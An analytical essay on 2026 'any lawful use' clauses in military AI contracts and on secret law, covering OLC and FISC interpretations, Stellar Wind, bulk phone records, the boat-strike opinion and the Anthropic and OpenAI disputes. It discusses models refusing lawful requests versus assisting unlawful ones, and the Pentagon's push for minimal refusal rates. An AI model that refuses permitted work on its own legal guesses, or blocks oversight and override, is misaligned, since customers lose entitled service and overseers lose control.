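# Can an AI System Honor a Lawful-Use-Only Clause When the Law Is Secret?

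## What a lawful-use clause asks and what makes a law secret

A lawful-use clause is a contract term that lets a customer use a product for any lawful purpose and no other. In January 2026, Pete Hegseth, head of the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense), issued an AI strategy that made such clauses standard policy for American military AI. The Department of War (2026) gave its procurement officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Vendors, the companies that develop the models, would then supply them under a limit set by law, but some of that law is secret. Officials follow classified interpretations of statutes and the Constitution that neither vendors nor their models normally have access to.

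Suppose an intelligence agency buys phone-location records from a data broker, a firm that collects and resells personal information. The records contain device numbers, coordinates and times, but no names. An analyst asks a language model to match the devices to named residents of an American city from where each phone spends the night. A careful reader of the published statute on the privacy of communications records might well conclude that the agency needs a warrant, but government lawyers have concluded in a classified opinion that the statute allows the matching without one. The model has the request, the records and the published statute, but not the opinion. Is the use lawful, and how would the model or its vendor know?

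Most of this case is real. Senator Ron Wyden (2026), in *Wyden Warns of AI-Powered Surveillance and Calls for Reforms to FISA*, told the Senate that the FBI, the immigration and border agencies and the Pentagon can buy Americans' location data without a warrant. He had also asked several leading AI companies whether agencies could use their products to analyze such data in bulk, and none denied that they could. The classified opinion on purchased records is invented, since the government defends its purchases in public. But secret interpretations of surveillance law do exist. Wyden, who sits on the Intelligence Committee, said in the same speech that several administrations had relied on one concerning Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which allows the government to collect foreigners' communications without individual warrants. He could not describe the interpretation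 in public.

### The clause and the usage policy

A usage policy is a vendor's own list of what customers may and may not do with its product. The vendor can read this list and may use it to forbid things that the law permits. Hegseth's memorandum contrasted the two arrangements by directing the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

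A lawful-use clause takes all its content from the statutes, rulings and directives that apply to the use, some of which the customer may have written. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, a guest post by anonymous readers who consulted an expert in national security law, gives autonomous weapons as an example. As far as its writers know, the only American rules specific to such weapons are Pentagon policies, which the Pentagon can change. An analysis in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, argues more broadly that a contract relying on outside law to set its limits in effect lets the Pentagon interpret them.

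A model can fail a lawful-use clause by helping with an unlawful use, but also by refusing a lawful one, which denies the customer something the contract promised. Under a usage policy, a vendor could tell its model to refuse anything doubtful. A lawful-use clause makes that caution a failure, so the vendor has to determine correctly what the law allows.

### Facts, interpretations and rules

"Secret" can describe the facts of an operation, the interpretation of a public law, or a rule itself. In the phone-location case, the secret facts include whose records the agency bought and what it wants the names for. The secret interpretation is the classified opinion about the published statute. A secret rule might be an unpublished directive that authorizes the matching or orders analysts to delete the results after a month.

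Secret facts are a serious obstacle, but a vendor that knows the rule can still say which facts would matter, ask for them, and decline to proceed without them. When the rule or its interpretation is secret, the vendor does not know what to ask. The clause then fails because the vendor has agreed to a limit it cannot determine.

A secret interpretation of a published statute is probably more likely to mislead than a rule that is entirely secret. A reader who finds no published rule has some reason to suspect a gap, but one who finds a statute will rely on its text and may confidently reach a different answer from the one officials act on. Elizabeth Goitein (2016), in *The New Era of Secret Law*, a study for the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, observes that in such cases the published law misleads the public about the rules the government follows. She also doubts that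 an administration would run an official program against the plain terms of a statute without first obtaining a secret legal justification. If she is right, classified interpretations will tend to exist where the published text seems to forbid an official program.

Secret law consists of legal rules or interpretations that bind officials but that the government withholds from the public. It includes classified interpretations of published statutes or the Constitution. Goitein considers a pronouncement law if officials treat it as binding and it sets a standard for future conduct, so a one-off order to carry out an operation does not qualify. She calls a law secret even if a few members of Congress have seen it.

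Four sources of secret law matter most here:

- The Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), part of the Justice Department, gives legal advice that binds the whole executive branch. It does so in formal opinions, but also in emails and phone calls, and officials treat the informal advice as binding too.
- The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC) approves surveillance in closed proceedings where it usually hears only the government. Its orders bind the agencies that apply to it and the companies that it orders to assist them.
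- Presidential directives on national security bind executive agencies with the same force as executive orders, and they stay in effect under later presidents until one of them acts to change them.
- Unpublished agency rules bind an agency's own staff. Goitein found that the CIA had published nine final rules since 1994, none of them about its core work.

A single document can be partly public and partly secret. The public text of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a directive on AI in national security, bars agencies from using AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities". It also provides for a classified annex within 90 days. A vendor cannot check whether that annex affects what counts as authorized.

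Secrecy can hide limits as well as permissions. On March 17, 2026, the FISC found what Wyden called major compliance problems in the Section 702 program, and the opinion went to Congress in classified form. The legal deadline for declassifying it had passed by late September, according to Baratta (2026) in *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion*. A month later, Laperruque (2026) argued in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* that the continued withholding was illegal. EPIC, a privacy group, has sued for the opinion and describes the FISC's order as the only legal document sustaining the program while Congress tries to put it back into statute. A vendor whose model worked on Section 702 data during those months could have been assisting with a practice the court had already faulted, and could not have learned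 this from any public text.

### Two meanings of "lawful"

Even with every document on the table, "lawful" would be ambiguous. The executive reading of a law is what the executive branch holds it to mean. The court reading is what an ordinary court would hold after hearing both sides. (The FISC is a court, but with only the government before it, it does not usually supply the court reading in this sense.)

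The two readings can diverge in the phone-location case even without secrecy. FedScoop (2026) reported that when Wyden asked FBI Director Kash Patel to commit to not buying Americans' location data, Patel answered under oath that the bureau buys commercially available information consistent with the Constitution and the Electronic Communications Privacy Act. That is a publicly stated executive reading. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the government generally needs a warrant to obtain a customer's past location records from a phone company, but the case did not deal with purchases from brokers. A court might extend the ruling to those purchases, on the ground that the records reveal just as much whoever sells them, or might decline, on the ground that the government compelled nobody. Even with all this information, a model would still have to decide which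 reading the contract meant.

The executive branch's reading of the law usually prevails. Goitein quotes the standard description of OLC's views, which settle a legal question "short of subsequent judicial review", and points out that many national security questions never get that review. People cannot challenge a program in court if they do not know about it. *All Lawful Use* describes the same effect in foreign surveillance law, where the president's claim of inherent power has become the government's standard argument for lawfulness because judges have declined to hear the challenges. Relying on the executive reading also protects officials afterwards. Michael Mukasey, an attorney general under George W. Bush, said that the Justice Department could not prosecute a person for relying on an OLC opinion.

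Neither reading makes the clause easy to honor. If "lawful" means the executive reading, the customer's own branch of government decides what the customer may do, so the clause restrains the customer only as far as government lawyers do. If it means the court reading, the vendor has an independent standard, but to apply it the vendor must predict a ruling that may never come, about a program it can barely see. The government can also fairly object that an army cannot easily run operations on a contractor's guess about what a judge would say.

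### What it takes to honor the clause

To honor a lawful-use clause, a party must know the rule, know the facts of the use, and be able to stop or refuse it. That party may be the vendor, which has the contract but may never see the analyst's request, or the model, which sees the request but perhaps not the contract.

Honoring the clause takes more than complying with it. A model that does whatever it is told will never take part in an unlawful use as long as its customer obeys the law. But in that case only the customer is honoring the clause, because the model would have followed instructions from a customer who broke the law in the same way.

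Knowing the rule means knowing the interpretation actually in use, including any classified one. An official's assurance that a lawful basis exists may be good evidence, but it doesn't provide that knowledge. The model also needs to know the facts, and the analyst's request shows it a table of coordinates. The legal answer could depend on facts the table may not include, such as whether the agency bought the records or compelled a company to produce them, whether the people are Americans, and whether anyone approved the search.

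Being able to stop an unlawful use is separate from knowing that it is unlawful, and federal policy works against that ability. NSPM-11 directs agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that service members depend on. The memorandum does not mention refusals by the model, although a refusal trained in by the vendor could arguably count as the vendor preventing use.

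There is some evidence that the Pentagon has wanted fewer refusals too. In *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, Biddle (2026) published a contract document, released under the Freedom of Information Act, that sought a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says that this was a draft, that it rejected the language, and that the signed agreement does not contain it. A government lawyer told the reporter that the document was the signed version but retracted this within hours, so the document is better evidence of what the Pentagon asked for than of what it got. The request still matters because a refusal rate counts all refusals, including correct refusals of unlawful orders.

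### Why publish the law at all

The legal theorist Lon Fuller made the classic case for publishing laws, and included promulgation among his eight principles for judging a legal system. He conceded that hardly anyone reads the laws, but thought that even one reader in a hundred was enough to justify publishing them, because publication exposes laws to criticism and gives the public a check on officials who disregard them. He also treated failure to publish as a way of failing to make law at all. On that view, a classified interpretation is not law, and "lawful" in a contract could refer only to the published text. In American practice, however, officials treat unpublished OLC opinions as binding.

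Some defenders of secrecy accept a narrower principle, that a law must be known to those who have to follow it. Under that principle, rules for officials could be kept secret from everyone else. Goitein answers that the government's duties often correspond to private rights. A surveillance rule, for example, imposes no duties on the person under surveillance but determines how much privacy that person has. A lawful-use clause raises another problem for the narrower principle. The vendor is not an official, but its contractual duties now depend on what the rules for officials mean, so it too has to follow them.

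The stronger reply is that an interpretation may reveal intelligence methods. Lawyers write opinions about particular operations, and it can be impossible to disclose their reasoning without exposing operational details. Sometimes just knowing that an agency sought advice would suggest that it was planning something. Congress accepts a version of this concern. In a letter that appears in the Office of Senator Ron Wyden's *Wyden Secures Commitment to Release Classified Surveillance Opinion Before FISA 702 Debate* (2026), the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee pressed for release of the March FISC opinion and described a release "consistent with the protection of sources and methods".

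Goitein thinks the argument would also justify classifying the statutes on criminal wiretaps and foreign intelligence surveillance, which nobody proposes, since targets can learn from them what the government can do. The government once said that its bulk collection of phone records depended on secrecy, but it later ran a narrower replacement under public law without conceding that the program had become useless. Lawyers who expect publication can also separate the legal analysis from operational detail, as the FISC began to do in some opinions after 2013.

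This seems right for the phone-location case. The FBI's director has already acknowledged the purchases in an open hearing, and a target would learn little more from hearing that government lawyers think the statute allows matching. It is less convincing when the legal question involves a technique that nobody outside the government suspects, because it is hard to state the interpretation without revealing the technique. For such cases, Goitein proposes releasing a heavily redacted text or a very general summary immediately, and the full interpretation when the operation ends. The public would then know that a secret interpretation exists, but a vendor still couldn't tell whether it covered a particular request.

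## How classified legal interpretations come to govern what agencies do

A classified interpretation usually starts when officials are unsure whether the law allows something they want to do. If the question is serious enough, they take it to OLC. Ryan Watzel, a career lawyer at OLC, described this procedure under oath in *Declaration of Ryan Watzel* (2026), while defending the office's refusal to release an opinion on military strikes against boats suspected of carrying drugs.

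### From a question to a binding answer

The client, which may be an agency or the White House, supplies both the question and the facts. In the boat-strike case, White House lawyers who advise the National Security Council asked for the advice, and the opinion has a statement of facts attached. OLC got its facts from the council's staff or from other parts of the executive branch. OLC therefore gives its opinion on the situation as the client describes it. If the description is wrong, or the operation later changes, the opinion may not cover what the agency is doing, and a reader would need both the opinion and the facts to notice.

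OLC's lawyers may give advice orally and write it down later. They discussed the boat strikes with senior lawyers from the White House and three agencies at a meeting several weeks before finishing the written opinion. A written opinion may therefore record advice that officials have already acted on.

OLC publishes some opinions after consulting the client and keeps the rest confidential. Watzel's main reason for this confidentiality is that officials will not ask frank questions if they expect the public to read the answers. They might ask for less detailed oral advice instead, or hesitate to ask at all. This worry seems fair, since forced disclosure could leave less of the law in writing. An opinion can therefore stay secret because it contains classified information or because it is confidential advice to a client, and declassifying it removes only the first reason.

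According to Watzel, agencies follow OLC by "custom and practice" on what they may lawfully do, but the client decides whether to do it. An OLC opinion therefore permits an action without ordering it. That permission matters a great deal in practice, because officials who might otherwise have refused an order on legal grounds now have an authoritative answer that it is lawful.

Some classified interpretations come from the FISC instead. The Justice Department applies for an order, a judge decides whether the statute allows it, and the order takes effect in secret. The judge may sign without writing an opinion, in which case the interpretation exists only as an assumption behind the order.

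Neither kind of interpretation expires on its own. OLC can withdraw an opinion, government lawyers can move a program to a different legal basis, a court can reject the reading, or Congress can change the statute. Secrecy makes the last two much less likely. A court can respond quickly to a published opinion. According to The Standing's *DOJ opinion declares Presidential Records Act unconstitutional* (2026), OLC advised in one such opinion in April 2026 that the president need not comply with the law on preserving White House records. On May 20, a federal judge found the law likely constitutional and ordered most White House staff to obey it. The court provisionally rejected OLC's reading in less than two months, whereas classified readings have lasted for years.

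### Stellar Wind

In early October 2001, President George W. Bush authorized the National Security Agency (NSA) to collect phone and Internet metadata in bulk, meaning records of who contacted whom and when, but not the content. Under the same program, code-named Stellar Wind, the NSA could also intercept the content of international calls and emails if it believed that a party had ties to terrorism. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act ordinarily required the government to get an order from the FISC before wiretapping people in the United States, but the NSA had none. The government did not officially acknowledge the early bulk collection until December 2013 (Donesa, 2014, *Is "Secret Law" Really Either?*).

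John Yoo, a deputy at OLC, wrote the first memo on the program's legality on November 2, 2001, about a month after the president authorized the program. He argued that the Constitution gives the president, as commander in chief, power to gather intelligence on an enemy without a warrant. He also argued that a statute should not be read to restrict that power unless Congress had plainly said so, and in his view Congress had not. He thought the searches were reasonable under the Fourth Amendment, given the threat of another attack.

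The published statute made this hard to guess. Congress had described the statute's procedures as the exclusive means of conducting such surveillance. It had also allowed the attorney general to authorize wiretaps without a court order for 15 days after a declaration of war. A reader would infer that after those 15 days the government needed either a court order or a new law. In a joint unclassified report of July 2009, five inspectors general criticized Yoo for omitting *Youngstown*, the Supreme Court's leading case on a president who acts against the will of Congress.

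Almost nobody could have made that criticism at the time, because the White House controlled who learned of the program. For its first year and a half, Yoo was the only lawyer at OLC who knew of it, and his own superior did not know about it. The NSA's lawyers could read the president's authorization, which they judged lawful on their own analysis, but not the memos that explained why the Justice Department thought it lawful. When they asked to see the memos, the vice president's counsel, David Addington, refused. But a draft history by the NSA's inspector general, leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013, records that Addington read a few paragraphs to an NSA lawyer over a secure phone line. Jack Goldsmith, who took over OLC in October 2003, later wrote that before he arrived not even the NSA's lawyers had been allowed to see the analysis.

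The NSA's lawyers had clearances, knew the facts of the program and worked for the agency running it. A vendor trying to apply a lawful-use clause lacks these advantages, and even the NSA's lawyers could not read the interpretation under which the executive branch considered their agency's work lawful.

Goldsmith and his colleague Patrick Philbin concluded that Yoo's memos had serious legal and factual flaws, including an inaccurate description of part of the collection. In March 2004 the Justice Department refused to certify the program. President Bush renewed it anyway, with the White House counsel signing in place of the attorney general. Senior officials prepared to resign, and Bush then agreed to changes. The NSA stopped collecting Internet metadata in bulk but resumed a few months later under a FISC order. In May 2004 Goldsmith wrote a new opinion that relied mainly on Congress's 2001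 authorization to use military force against those responsible for the September 11 attacks.

The episode gives some support to people who trust internal review. Government lawyers found the errors without a leak or a lawsuit, and they risked their jobs over them. But this took a change of personnel and more than two years. The statute's text stayed the same throughout, so an outsider reading it in 2002 and again in late 2004 would have seen no sign that the government had replaced its legal justification for the program.

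### How "relevant" came to cover nearly every call

In May 2006 the government moved the bulk collection of phone records from the president's claimed authority to Section 215 of the Patriot Act. That provision let the FBI ask the FISC for an order to produce business records. Congress had just amended it to require facts showing reasonable grounds to believe that the records were "relevant to an authorized investigation". The government asked the court to make major phone companies turn over nearly all their call records every day, and the court agreed.

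The argument for calling all the phone records relevant ran roughly as follows. The FBI had open investigations of al-Qaeda and related groups, and investigators who knew one suspect's number wanted to find that suspect's unknown contacts. The records of those contacts were mixed in with everyone else's, and no one could pick them out beforehand. Analysts could trace them only if the NSA combined different companies' records and kept them for several years. The whole collection was therefore relevant because the search would not work without it, even though almost every record in it concerned people of no interest to investigators.

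The court's orders limited searching instead of collection. An analyst needed a reasonable suspicion that a number was associated with a listed terrorist group before using it to start a search, but could then follow its links to contacts, contacts of contacts and one step further. These restrictions were real, but they were not in the statute, and the statute's own restriction, relevance, no longer excluded much. Goitein summarizes the interpretation as allowing the collection of vast amounts of irrelevant records so long as relevant ones were thought to be among them.

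The FISC renewed the orders about every 90 days for seven years before any of its judges wrote an opinion explaining why the records were relevant. That opinion came in August 2013, two months after *The Guardian* published one of the orders, which Snowden had leaked. Until then, a person with full access to the court's files would have found the court's conclusion and the government's arguments for it, but no judge's reasoning about relevance.

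Once the program was public, ordinary courts began to hear both sides, and they disagreed. In December 2013 one federal trial judge found that the program probably violated the Constitution, and eleven days later another upheld it. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which had lost the second case, appealed. In *ACLU v. Clapper* (2015), the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit held that Section 215 had never authorized the program. The judges objected mainly to the last step of the government's argument, that a record is relevant because it might become useful to some later inquiry. On that reading, they reasoned, the requirement of a particular "authorized investigation" would have no effect. They noted that grand jury subpoenas can be broad but have some limit of subject or time, while the phone program had neither.

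In June 2015, Congress voted to end bulk collection under Section 215 after a 180-day transition. The government asked to keep collecting in the meantime, and a FISC judge approved, noting that the Second Circuit's decisions did not bind the FISC and that he disagreed with its analysis. For several months, then, the program had the approval of the court that supervised it even though a federal appeals court had ruled it unlawful.

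The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit decided *United States v. Moalin* in 2020, five years after the phone-records program had ended. Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego cab driver, had been convicted of sending money to al-Shabaab, a Somali militant group, and officials had publicly cited his case as a success for the program. The court held that the collection had violated the surveillance statute and might well have violated the Fourth Amendment. It upheld his conviction because it found that the phone records had not tainted the evidence at trial. The judges added that any impression officials had given that the records were important to the case was inconsistent with the classified file.

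If a model in 2010 had to decide whether collecting all those records was lawful, a careful reading of Section 215 might well have led it to the answer the Second Circuit gave five years later, that it was not. But the model would then have refused a program that the FISC had repeatedly approved. The customer would have called the refusal a breach of the lawful-use clause and could have produced the FISC's orders as proof. The courts that heard both sides eventually agreed with the refusal, but too late to help the vendor.

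### How many there are

In 2016, Goitein tried to count classified legal interpretations, using released government documents and conversations with officials. At least 74 OLC opinions, memos and letters on national security, written between 2002 and 2009, were still entirely classified. At least a fifth of all OLC opinions from 1998 to 2013 were classified when she wrote. She also learned of 25 to 30 FISC opinions or orders from mid-2003 to mid-2013 that the attorney general considered significant and that remained secret.

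These counts are minimums, and Goitein warns that the picture is incomplete because agencies keep no systematic record of their own secrecy. The counts also stop in 2013, before Congress required the government to release significant FISC opinions at least in redacted or summary form, so they are weak evidence of how much secret law there is in 2026. The number of documents probably matters less than how many people each one affects. A single unexplained reading of "relevant" covered the phone calls of most Americans, while an opinion on a one-time operation might affect a handful of people.

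### The boat-strike opinion

The most important classified opinion publicly known in late 2026 concerns the use of lethal force. The following chronology comes from *Opinion & Order* (2026) by Judge Engelmayer, who is hearing a Freedom of Information Act suit by the ACLU and the Center for Constitutional Rights in federal court in New York. On July 25, 2025, President Trump directed the Pentagon to use military force against foreign criminal groups that the administration had designated as terrorist organizations. Hegseth ordered strikes on suspected drug vessels on August 5. The first strikes came on September 2, and OLC finished its opinion on September 5. By the end of September 2026, the strikes had killed 234 people, according to the ACLU's *Court Rejects Bulk of Trump Administration's Rationale* (2026).

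The opinion reportedly treats the strikes as lawful acts in an armed conflict with drug cartels and concludes that the personnel who carry them out are immune from prosecution. The ACLU calls the killings murder, arguing that the military may not kill civilians merely because it suspects them of smuggling. Most people who read the published law on homicide and the use of force would at least hesitate to call the strikes lawful.

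The government's *Reply Memorandum of Law* (Clayton and Aronoff, 2026) told the court that only four copies of the opinion exist in the executive branch, all on paper. The Pentagon keeps one in a safe in its general counsel's office, and nobody may read it without clearance from the general counsel or his immediate staff. The government offered these details to show that it had kept the advice confidential. Putting a model on a classified network would therefore not give it access to the opinion, because the opinion is not stored there.

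Officers in the field work from other documents. In April 2026 Senator Tim Kaine asked General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, what could justify striking a boat without evidence that it carried drugs. Caine replied that a classified order to the regional command sets out what counts as a legally valid target, and that he trusted commanders to be "rigorously following that legal opinion". Kaine said he had read the opinion but could not discuss it, and he also referred to a secret list of designated organizations. If the Pentagon used a commercial model to help sort vessels by the criteria in that order, the model would need the opinion, the order, the list and the facts about the boat to check whether an answer was lawful. The government has classified at least the first three.

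Much of the lawsuit depends on whether an opinion like this is law or, as the government says, advice. U.S. Department of Justice (2026) argued in a July letter to the judge that even final legal advice is only one of many inputs into a decision on military action. Clayton and Aronoff had similarly argued, in response to Caine's testimony, that following a lawyer's advice does not make it policy, because otherwise officials would lose confidentiality whenever they followed it. Engelmayer disagreed on September 30, finding that the Pentagon had treated the opinion as its effective law and policy on the strikes. Under the working-law doctrine, an agency cannot apply a body of secret law and withhold it as advice, so the government lost the protections for internal deliberations and attorney-client communications.

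Engelmayer's reasoning seems closer to how the opinion functions. OLC's advice settles the question for the whole executive branch, whereas a private lawyer's client can reject the advice or ask another lawyer, and that advice protects nobody from prosecution. If the reported passage on immunity is accurate, the opinion was meant for people who would rely on it without ever having a chance to question it.

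The judge did not order the opinion's release. A separate privilege protects advice to the president, and it can cover a whole document even if an agency has adopted it. The government may lose that privilege if it circulated the opinion beyond the president's close advisers for other purposes, so the judge ordered it to tell him, privately if it wished, who had read the opinion and why. The government asked him to withdraw the order, but he refused on October 27, calling its arguments "baseless". The government has given him the opinion to read in private, and it made further filings in November. ACLU's *FOIA Case Seeking the Trump Administration's Legal Justification for Deadly Boat Strikes* lists the filings through November 18 and shows no release of the opinion. OLC released part of one other document in March. Even if the plaintiffs defeat the remaining privilege claim, the judge must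 still rule on the government's argument that the opinion is properly classified.

### Section 702 and the companies that must assist

A secret interpretation can be narrower than the law's public text. Section 702, under which the government collects foreigners' communications, lets it compel "electronic communication service providers" to help. In 2022 the FISC ruled that a particular company did not fit the definition of a provider, and a review court agreed in 2023. The public versions of the rulings do not reveal what kind of company it was, but *The New York Times* reported that the dispute concerned data centers.

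Congress responded in April 2024 by widening the definition. It now covers any service provider with access to equipment that people use, or may use, to transmit or store communications, with exceptions for homes, hotels, restaurants and some other places. Read literally, that could include a landlord with a key to the server room or a firm that repairs routers. Wyden called the change one of the most dramatic and terrifying expansions of government surveillance authority in history. The Justice Department said it would apply the new language only to the type of provider involved in the court case, but it kept that type secret. The Senate Intelligence Committee then tried to write the promise into law by referring to the classified rulings, but the final bill that December omitted the provision.

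If the department has kept its promise, the rule in practice is much milder than the statute, but a company reading the statute cannot tell whether that rule applies to it. An AI model applying a lawful-use clause would have the same problem. If it relied on the published definition, it might approve a demand that the department had promised not to make, and it would have no way of finding out.

The 2024 law extended Section 702 only until April 2026. The statute has now expired, but the surveillance program continues under the FISC's March order because Congress provided years ago that orders already in force would outlast it. FISC approvals normally last up to a year, so this one would run until about March 2027. The public cannot read the court's full reasons for approving the surveillance.

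Wyden had raised similar concerns before his warning this year about a secret interpretation of Section 702. In May 2011, when Congress was about to extend Section 215, he proposed an amendment declaring that officials should not secretly reinterpret public laws in ways the public would not expect. He told the Senate that Americans would be stunned and angry when they learned how the government had interpreted the Patriot Act. At an open hearing in March 2013, he asked the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, whether the NSA collected any kind of data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered "No, sir", then added "not wittingly". The phone-records order leaked three months later.

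That record is a good reason to take the 2026 warning seriously, though it does not show what the interpretation is or whether a court would reject it. A vendor that heard the warning would have reason to suspect the whole program but no way to tell which requests to suspect.

### Whether telling Congress was enough

Christopher Donesa, who worked on these laws and was chief counsel to the House Intelligence Committee until 2013, rejects the idea that Section 215 was secret law. The text was public from 2001. Congress passed it without a secret session or a classified annex, and members debated it openly for years. The government did not rely on it for phone records until 2006. On his account, the interpretation changed, as interpretations of statutes routinely do.

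The Constitution lets each house of Congress make its own rules and keep parts of its proceedings secret. The House used that power to give its Intelligence Committee exclusive authority to study intelligence sources and methods, and it barred the committee from sharing such information with other members except through set procedures. Donesa argues that if the House chose to have a few members supervise secret programs on behalf of all, then informing those members was informing the House in the way it had asked for. He also thinks this arrangement helps oversight, because the executive branch would tell Congress less if every member could read everything.

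The record of who knew gives him some support. Before 2006 the government had briefed the intelligence committees, congressional leaders and a few senior members who controlled spending. In January 2007 it told the judiciary committees, which handle surveillance legislation, that the FISC was now supervising the program, and offered them details. In December 2009 it sent the intelligence committees a letter describing the bulk collection and asked them to make it available to every member of Congress before the vote on renewal. Congress renewed Section 215 in 2010 and 2011.

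This is a fairly strong defense of the votes. Legislators routinely vote for bills they have not read or do not understand, and nobody thinks that makes the resulting statutes invalid. But when an agency interprets an ordinary statute too broadly, the people affected can find out and sue, newspapers can report it, and legislators who missed the problem can learn of it before the next vote. Donesa's comparison with ordinary statutes leaves out these ways of correcting a mistake, which began to work for Section 215 only after the 2013 leak. A month later the House came within a dozen votes of defunding the program, and within two years Congress had ended it.

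Congress also received less notice than the dates suggest. The House Intelligence Committee did not pass the 2011 letter on to other House members, although the previous year's election had brought in dozens who had never seen the first one. The Second Circuit rejected the government's claim that Congress had approved the program by renewing the statute. The judges explained that courts sometimes presume legislators accept a settled interpretation when they reenact a law, but that this makes little sense when many members of Congress, and the whole public, did not know about the interpretation. Donesa wrote the year before the ruling, so he could not respond to it.

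He concedes in a footnote that if any secret law lay behind bulk collection, it was the 2001 authorization for military force, which the executive branch had read "extraordinarily broadly" to support activities that Congress never debated. This weakens the broader defense, because the authorization was just as public as Section 215. If a broad secret reading of the authorization could count as secret law, Section 215's publication does not settle whether a secret reading of it could count too.

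The same arrangement applies to the boat-strike opinion, which involves a different kind of law. Members of Congress and their staff have been able to read it since mid-November 2025. One senator said afterward that it "would not constrain any use of force anywhere in the world". Another member could call that an exaggeration, but neither could quote the opinion to prove it. Donesa may be right that reading rooms of this kind satisfy Congress's own rules. But they were never designed to tell anyone else what the law is, and a company that has promised to supply its model for lawful uses only cannot read the opinion there.

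## Who decides what is lawful under the 2026 military AI contracts

The dispute over lawful-use clauses began with Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. By January 2026 Anthropic's usage policy for the military permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In fall 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for its staff. Officials told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a contract "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions. These facts and most of the dates that follow are undisputed and come from *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling by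 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in Anthropic's later lawsuit.

Hegseth's memorandum of January 9 made this demand on one company a rule for all of them, with a deadline that fell on July 8. Hegseth did not define "lawful" or name anyone to settle disagreements about it. In the memorandum, the Department of War also announced a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with authority to waive requirements that do not come from statute. Emil Michael, the under secretary who was negotiating with Anthropic, was to set up the board. Many of the rules on military AI are Pentagon policies, so the department's lead negotiator would also oversee a process for waiving some of the rules that "lawful" might refer to.

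On February 24 Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that the Pentagon's other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over it. Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, Hegseth would declare it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military systems. He warned that he might instead use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without restrictions.

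On February 26, Amodei publicly refused to give the Pentagon the access it wanted, saying he could not do so "in good conscience." He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation.

The disagreement over wording was narrower than the public argument suggested. *A Tale of Three Contracts* (Zvi, 2026), a commentator's account based partly on private sources, reports that the Pentagon wanted to promise to keep the ability to override or disable the system "as appropriate". Anthropic's lawyers thought the phrase would let the Pentagon escape the promise by deciding that an override was not appropriate. In the last days of the talks, the Pentagon was reportedly willing to drop most uses of the phrase, but it insisted on being able to analyze large amounts of third-party and public data about Americans.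 If so, the talks failed over a use very similar to the phone-location case.

On the afternoon of February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain designation. OpenAI, which had started negotiating two days earlier, signed its own agreement that evening. A federal judge overturned the designation in August.

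### OpenAI's published terms

The contract wording in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) first allows the department to use the system "for all lawful purposes", then sets limits, nearly all of which refer to the law or to Pentagon policy.

The limit on weapons, for example, bars the system from directing autonomous weapons on its own only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". No American law prohibits the military from using lethal autonomous weapons, as Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) noted in a July letter to Hegseth. The main rule is Pentagon Directive 3000.09, which requires that commanders be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The Pentagon decides what level is appropriate and can rewrite the directive. OpenAI's contract also cites the directive for a requirement to test autonomous systems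 before using them. It is unclear whether the Barrier Removal Board could waive that requirement, but Hegseth listed testing and evaluation policies among the "blockers" he wanted to eliminate.

Under the contract, any handling of private information for intelligence work must comply with the Fourth Amendment, the National Security Act, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, Executive Order 12333 (the main presidential order on intelligence activities) and certain Pentagon directives. The contract also prohibits "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, but only "as consistent with these authorities". Government lawyers have written classified opinions about these authorities. John Yoo concluded in secret memos that Stellar Wind was compatible with both the Fourth Amendment and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Under the executive branch's interpretation,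 the program would therefore have satisfied this clause in 2002.

The original wording did not clearly cover purchased data. SiliconANGLE (2026), citing an Axios report, said the wording mentioned only "private information", which left the Pentagon free to use personal data from brokers. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Fortune (2026) that the government may lawfully buy such data, and that using AI to analyze huge amounts of it could amount to mass surveillance in practice. OpenAI had told the public that the department considered mass domestic surveillance illegal. Both statements could be true if the department does not count the analysis of purchased records as surveillance.

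After protests from users and from employees at OpenAI and Google, OpenAI announced an amendment on March 2. The amendment bars the department, "consistent with applicable laws", from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. It also states that the department understands this to prohibit deliberate tracking, surveillance or monitoring of Americans, including with commercially acquired personal information. OpenAI added that the department had affirmed that its intelligence agencies would not use the service without a new agreement. Fortune (2026) reported that Katrina Mulligan, who runs OpenAI's national security partnerships, named the NSA, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the Defense Intelligence Agency among the excluded agencies. The new contract language OpenAI published does not contain this exclusion.

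The amendment's opening words might mean that the department may not use the system for domestic surveillance, and that existing law supports this ban. Or they might mean that the department must refrain only as far as existing law requires. In *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026), Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, leans towards the second, weaker reading. She points out that the rest of the published text also defines its limits by reference to authorities that the Pentagon interprets.

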